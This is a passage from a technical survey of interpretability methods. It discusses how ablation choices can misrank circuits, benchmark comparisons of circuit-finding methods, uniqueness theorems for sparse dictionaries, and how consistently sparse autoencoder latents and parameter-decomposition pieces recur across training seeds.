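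Such compensation explains why the transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues trained on the final output did badly outside their training setting. The best per-layer transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by only 0.18 when they received those activations, but transcoders trained this way raised it by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received each other's errors. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting. An output test that used only the original model's activations would have ranked the transcoders above VPD.

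The tests on single latents are stronger than a comparison of outputs because they use interventions, but a successful intervention only supports the path it changes. The Jacobian test covers many more paths at once.

Some projects now combine several checks. *MechRL* (2026), for example, tests whether a circuit contains the parts that earlier researchers found, whether the behaviour collapses when the circuit is ablated, and whether a random circuit of the same size does worse. The last check takes little compute and identifies circuits that score well merely because they are large. The first check is not fully independent of the second, because the earlier researchers also relied on ablation.

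### Faithfulness scores that rank the worse circuit higher

Ablation also changes the conditions in which the remaining parts work. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this can make a worse circuit look better. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and scored each by the KL divergence between its predictions and the model's. They then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts (or, for one task, a valid answer), always with resample ablation. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts.

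Among circuits from four automated methods on four language-model tasks, the score misranked 18 percent of pairs when it used resample ablation, 28 percent with mean ablation and 41 percent with zero ablation. A separate experiment used edited circuits for the task of completing a range of years with a later year. There, zero ablation misranked 53 percent of the pairs, and the circuit with the better score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

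To test whether the signals replaced by ablation caused the misranking, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs and searched for a subset of those signals that would correct the ranking when restored, without changing the circuits. They found one for 96 pairs, and the correction held on both the prompts used for the search and new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of connections was enough. Because the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, the result shows that the replaced signals can cause misranking, but not that a typical restoration would fix it.

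The results for resample ablation are less worrying than they look as percentages. In the experiment with edited circuits, the median loss on the language-model tasks was one percentage point, or about three answers in 300 (100 prompts with three replacement prompts each). The measure of behaviour also uses ablation, so it does not measure the intact model directly. By this measure, a published circuit for completing Python documentation agreed with the model only 34 percent of the time. A circuit that does better with mean ablation than with resampling is therefore not necessarily further from the real mechanism.

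*CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of the methods that find circuits, and that research groups tend to build their own choice of ablation into their software. This makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

### Benchmarks with shared tests

Benchmarks at least hold the test constant. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared circuit-finding methods on four kinds of task in four language models, and also on a model that they had trained to contain a known circuit. Every score used activation patching. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share $k$ of the model's connections, their two measures are

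$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR is higher when circuits do the task better, and CMD is lower when they behave more like the model. If faithfulness is 0.8 over half the range of circuit sizes and 1.2 over the other half, CPR is 1, which looks perfect, but CMD is 0.2.

On average, the best method on both measures was a form of edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients at several points between two inputs. The table gives part of the results, and its last column is the probability that a method scores a connection in the known circuit higher than one outside it.

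| Method | CMD, name task, GPT-2 | CMD, name task, Qwen 2.5 | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Ablating each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| One gradient, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Several gradients between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Several gradients between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Ablating each connection separately gives its exact individual effect, yet this method did badly on Qwen 2.5 and on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow, but they also point out that individual effects may not predict the effect of ablating several connections together. The method that used a single gradient and mean ablation recovered the known circuit better than the method that did best overall, despite a much worse CMD on GPT-2. This is weak evidence because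 the models differ and there is only one known circuit, but it suggests that the method that finds the circuits most faithful to the network's output need not be the best at finding the real connections.

A public competition on the same benchmark improved the scores further. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new methods from three teams. Combining several existing methods raised the best CPR on the GPT-2 name task from 2.30 to 2.43. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. This method gave some of the lowest CMD scores, but it did worse than the best older method on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

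A CPR of 2.43 means the circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the full model did, much as the six subcomponents favoured "her". CPR is therefore useful for finding parts that help with a task, but CMD better measures how closely a circuit matches the model.

The second part of MIB tests whether a proposed variable is where researchers think it is. In 17 + 25, for example, adding the final digits carries a 1. If researchers replace the supposed carry signal with the one from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, this intervention worked as predicted in 54 percent of cases when researchers used directions trained to match the carry variable, 47 percent when they used plain coordinates of the activations, and 38 percent when they used SAE latents.

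Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons here, but their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, so the result counts against these SAEs without supporting the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues studied. The trained directions also had an advantage because they were fitted to the variable in advance. Neither set of rankings includes transcoders or parameter decomposition, so the comparison between those two still depends mainly on experiments by VPD's developers.

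## Whether the same parts are found twice

Ablation tests compare a division with the network it describes. Researchers can also compare two divisions by rerunning the same method from a different seed, the random starting point of training. If the first run found parts that the network uses, the second should find them again. This test is fair only if the data and the method's criteria allow just one answer. Mathematicians have worked out when there is only one answer for the activations of a single layer.

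### When sparsity fixes the answer

Let a layer's activations be $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and $z$ lists their strengths, at most $k$ of which are nonzero. Suppose first that we know $D$. If two such lists $z$ and $z'$ gave the same activations, then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries. So if any set of $2k$ columns of $D$ is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a linear combination of the others in the set, the two lists must be identical.

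The three arrows at 120 degrees meet this condition for $k = 1$ because any two of them are independent. They fail it for $k = 2$ because all three add up to zero. The first two features at strength 1 therefore give the same vector as the third at strength −1, and only the rule against negative strengths excludes the second reading. In a space with at least $2k$ dimensions, almost every dictionary meets the condition, but checking a particular large one is NP-hard.

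In practice nobody knows the dictionary $D$, but *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proved that enough varied samples determine it. Any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the samples with at most $k$ active entries per sample must have the same columns, up to order and scale.

The case $k = 2$ shows why. Samples in which only features 1 and 2 are active span a plane. If there are enough of these samples, the other dictionary must represent several of them with the same pair of columns, and that pair must span the same plane. The same is true of features 1 and 3. The two planes meet along the direction of feature 1, and a combinatorial argument shows that the other dictionary must have a column in that direction.

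"Enough" can be a very large number. With random strengths, it suffices to have $k + 1$ samples for every possible combination of $k$ features, or

$$(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$$

samples for $m$ features. For 100 features with three active, this is 646,800. For 16,384 features with 64 active, a common size for an SAE, it is more than $10^{182}$. Fewer samples may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

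*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extended the result to noisy data and to dictionaries of the wrong size. Errors in the recovered directions grow in proportion to the noise. Extra columns weaken the guarantee. If each of 100 features belongs to two of the sets of features that occur together, a dictionary with ten extra columns is guaranteed to contain only 90 of the true directions.

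### Features that always occur together

Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires that the sets containing a given feature have only that feature in common. Not every combination of features has to occur. But if features A and B always occur together, every set that contains A also contains B, and the condition fails.

If A and B always have equal strength, a single latent with the direction $a + b$ reconstructs both. This uses one active latent instead of two, so the sparsest description has no separate latent for A or B. If their strengths vary independently, one latent is not enough, but many pairs of directions in the plane spanned by $a$ and $b$ work equally well, so the data determine the plane but not which two directions in it are the features.

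Features that often occur apart can also merge. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active, so a sparsity penalty favours a "blue square" latent if the dictionary has room for it. That latent can reconstruct every blue square if blue and square have fixed strengths. It could not if the strengths varied independently, because blue squares would then fill part of a plane, and a single latent can only reconstruct points along a line.

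Trained SAEs also fall short of the theorems because they always leave some reconstruction error. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and no reconstruction error would have unique latents, up to order and scale. When some error remains, two dictionaries with similar errors can be quite different.

### Weights and features spread over layers

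The same mathematics can cover features that span layers, if crosscoders model those features correctly. Stacking the activations of all the layers into one vector gives each feature a single column, with a section for each layer. But the theorem would then determine only the feature's directions and strengths, not which layer computed it.

There seems to be no comparable theorem for pieces of the weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) addresses the related question of when the function a network computes determines all of its weights, apart from trivial changes. But someone decomposing a network already has its weights and needs to know whether there is only one right way to split them. Sometimes there isn't, as with the matrix that copies two numbers, so a uniqueness theorem would have to exclude such cases.

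### Two seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. Since latents have no natural order, the researchers used an algorithm to pair each latent with one from the other SAE, maximizing the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoders and once with the decoders. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

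Only 42 percent of the 32,768 latents passed. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima where training can end.

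Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activations well from that description. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something else. A single run therefore misses some interpretable features.

Latents can also match because of the experimental setup. Other researchers had matched latents from neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, but Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in the collection they used had started from the same seed.

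### Reproducible subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which latents recur. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active on a token. Again only the starting weights differed. For each latent $i$ in one SAE, they estimated the probability that it would reappear in another run:

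$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a decoder similarity of at least } 0.7}{95}.$$

About 52 percent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement, but they used a different model and layer, trained larger dictionaries and required the encoders to match.

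The type of SAE also matters:

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Longer training did not remove the instability. With ten billion tokens, about 8 percent of the TopK latents were still unstable.

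Unstable latents were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, and tended to respond to simpler things, such as fragments of words. To compare their importance, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of latents, with four times as many unstable as stable ones. Removing the unstable sets harmed both reconstruction and next-token prediction much less, even though at the average rates they would have had more activations (4 × 0.18 = 0.72, against 0.44). However, these results are averages over ordinary text, and a latent that matters a great deal on a few unusual inputs would hardly affect them.

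Unstable latents rarely had the same directions in different runs, but they occupied the same subspace. The main directions of this subspace in one run accounted for other runs' unstable latents almost as well as those runs' own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run finds the same region of activation space but divides it differently.

They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. We would expect this from the uniqueness condition, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

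This is good evidence that features can lie in a reproducible subspace even when they can't be identified individually, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in GPT-2. By their measure, the shared subspace has about 60 percent as many dimensions as the residual stream, so agreement on it is far less informative than agreement on directions.

### What larger dictionaries add

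If SAEs found a fixed list of features, a larger dictionary should keep the latents of a smaller one and add those it lacked. Leask and colleagues tested this with a method they call stitching, using eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with between 768 and 98,304 latents. An SAE's output is a sum with one term per latent, so it is possible to move latents from one SAE to another:

1. Compare the decoder of each latent in the larger SAE with every decoder in the smaller one.
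2. If the highest cosine similarity is below 0.7, call the latent novel and add it to the smaller SAE.
3. Otherwise, call it a reconstruction latent and swap it in for the similar latents in the smaller SAE. Adding it without removing them would count the same information twice.

Both steps reduced the reconstruction error on average. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77 when this latent was active (3.29 compared with 2.52) and by 0.48 when it was inactive. The smaller SAE was therefore missing some information entirely.

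Reconstruction latents are often narrower versions of latents in the smaller sparse autoencoder (SAE), a pattern called feature splitting. For example, one latent for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) splits into separate latents for its letters, its digits and encoded text. But some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

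To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five options 73 percent of the time.

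The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which supports the view that many latents in large dictionaries can be divided further. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so a large part of a typical latent is not a combination of these meta-latents. A network could also use "Einstein" as a separate feature and give it a direction close to those of scientists and Germans because all three have similar effects.

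### A theory of atomic features

Splitting and seed dependence both seem to count against a fixed list of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such a list could exist and still produce both. They assume that a model represents every input $x$ as

$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

with $M$ directions in $A$ and at most $K$ nonnegative strengths in $z(x)$. They also assume a stronger version of the independence condition, under which small errors in the activations cause only small errors in the strengths. The entries of $z$ are the atomic features.

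If every combination of $K$ features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, no exact dictionary can represent all the inputs with fewer than $K$ active features. A smaller dictionary would need at least $2K$ active features on some inputs. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who usually sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word when the two appear together, but describing a tree alone then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

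An SAE usually has too few latents to hold every feature. For this case Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Order the features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active. With suitable sparsity and well-behaved data, a nearly optimal dictionary of size $m$ recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j,$$

where $C$ is a constant. If the probabilities beyond the first $m$ features add up to 0.01 and $C$ is 3, this covers every feature that is active on at least 3 percent of inputs. Rarer features have no such guarantee and could differ between runs. Features that always occur together remain inseparable.

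The theory predicts that small dictionaries share many features with all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different texts share the features common in both sets of texts, and that very large dictionaries contain both general features and their special cases. Peng and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on vectors from two embedding models, each of which had turned 90 million texts into one vector per text.

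- Of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6 percent for one model and 69.4 percent for the other had a match in all five larger SAEs, again with a threshold of 0.7.
- SAEs trained on different data shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, gave at most 15 percent and a median of 1 percent.
- The largest two sizes were best at detecting both general and specific categories, such as letter prefixes, places and species.

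A general feature can disappear and come back as SAEs get larger, as happened with letter prefixes. In the smallest SAE, one latent for the prefix "a" fired on 96 percent of the examples that began with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the best "a" latent fired on only 24 percent of them, because a separate "ab" latent fired on most of the rest instead. At the largest sizes, detection of "a" improved again. But the larger SAEs could also use more latents at once, and the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed the same number. Splitting may therefore come partly from too strict a sparsity limit.

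These results are better evidence for a stable core of features than for a complete list of atoms. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 directions, or 2 percent of the largest dictionary. Leask and colleagues' doubts mostly concern the other 98 percent. The experiments also used the finished embeddings of whole texts, so they don't show that a language model computes with these features from layer to layer.

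### The same number of pieces

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) should avoid feature splitting because it requires that any combination of unneeded subcomponents can be removed. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by repeating their decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. In transcoders, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary.

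They also checked how many latents in a small dictionary had more than one match, with a similarity above 0.5, in a larger one. This was true of 57 percent of latents when a per-layer transcoder grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, but of only 2.7 percent of subcomponents when VPD's capacity grew eightfold. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because VPD's subcomponents had low similarity across runs in general, and a subcomponent with no match can't have more than one.

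Runs can find the same number of parts without finding the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues separately measured how similar the parts were across runs, by matching each part to its closest counterpart in a run with another seed and averaging the similarities.

| Parts compared | Average similarity across seeds |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on layer outputs | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on layer outputs | 0.61 |
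| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 |

The last figure is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their two directions, so two similarities of 0.5 give 0.25. Untrained pieces score 0.01, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect there may be a range of equally faithful decompositions, and they consider faithfulness more important than agreement between seeds.

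Agreement was better on a much narrower task. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decomposed only the parts of the same model that process "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and left the other weights in one large remainder. The directions that the pieces read were very similar across two seeds. The directions that query and key pieces write were somewhat less similar, perhaps because queries and keys can rotate together without changing the attention scores.

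They also decomposed the model for each prompt separately. Of the 77 pieces found using both prompts together, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate decompositions. However, the full decomposition uses 1,708 pieces on the same two prompts. With so little text, pieces that always act together can merge, so the agreement is between coarser parts whose boundaries depend on the chosen prompts.

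### What recurrence can establish

Frequently used parts recur most reliably, while the exact directions of rare latents often don't recur. In TopK transcoders, most of the latents that recurred across seeds were copies of single neurons, but this was not true of JumpReLU transcoders. Subspaces recur more reliably than the directions inside them, and Barez and colleagues note that broad clusters of related latents may be more consistent than single latents.

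Repeated searches for a circuit can select different neurons, even when the network is the same. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched a protein language model for the circuit that detects repeated sequences, using five seeds. Of the components that appeared in at least one of the five circuits, 45 of 47 MLP layers and 149 of 180 attention heads appeared in at least four, compared with only 3,394 of 9,461 neurons.

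A match between seeds is unlikely to be chance, because the cosine similarity of two random directions in 768 dimensions typically differs from zero by only about 0.04, far less than 0.7. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although many of the latents still received plausible descriptions. Stable latents therefore reflect something the network learned in training.

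But a part found in every run need not be one the network uses. PCA finds the same directions every time it runs on the same data, but those directions change when the data change. A sparsity penalty can also favour the same mistake in every run. The transcoder in Olah's toy example memorised a common input because this reduced the penalty, which would reward the same memorisation under another seed. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable but explained less of the variance.

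A part found in only one run may still be correct. Two runs could split the matrix that copies two numbers along different pairs of directions, and both could be right. The individual pieces would differ, but they would add up to the same matrix. Finding the same part again is stronger evidence when the runs use different data, dictionary sizes and methods, and when removing the part has the same effect each time.
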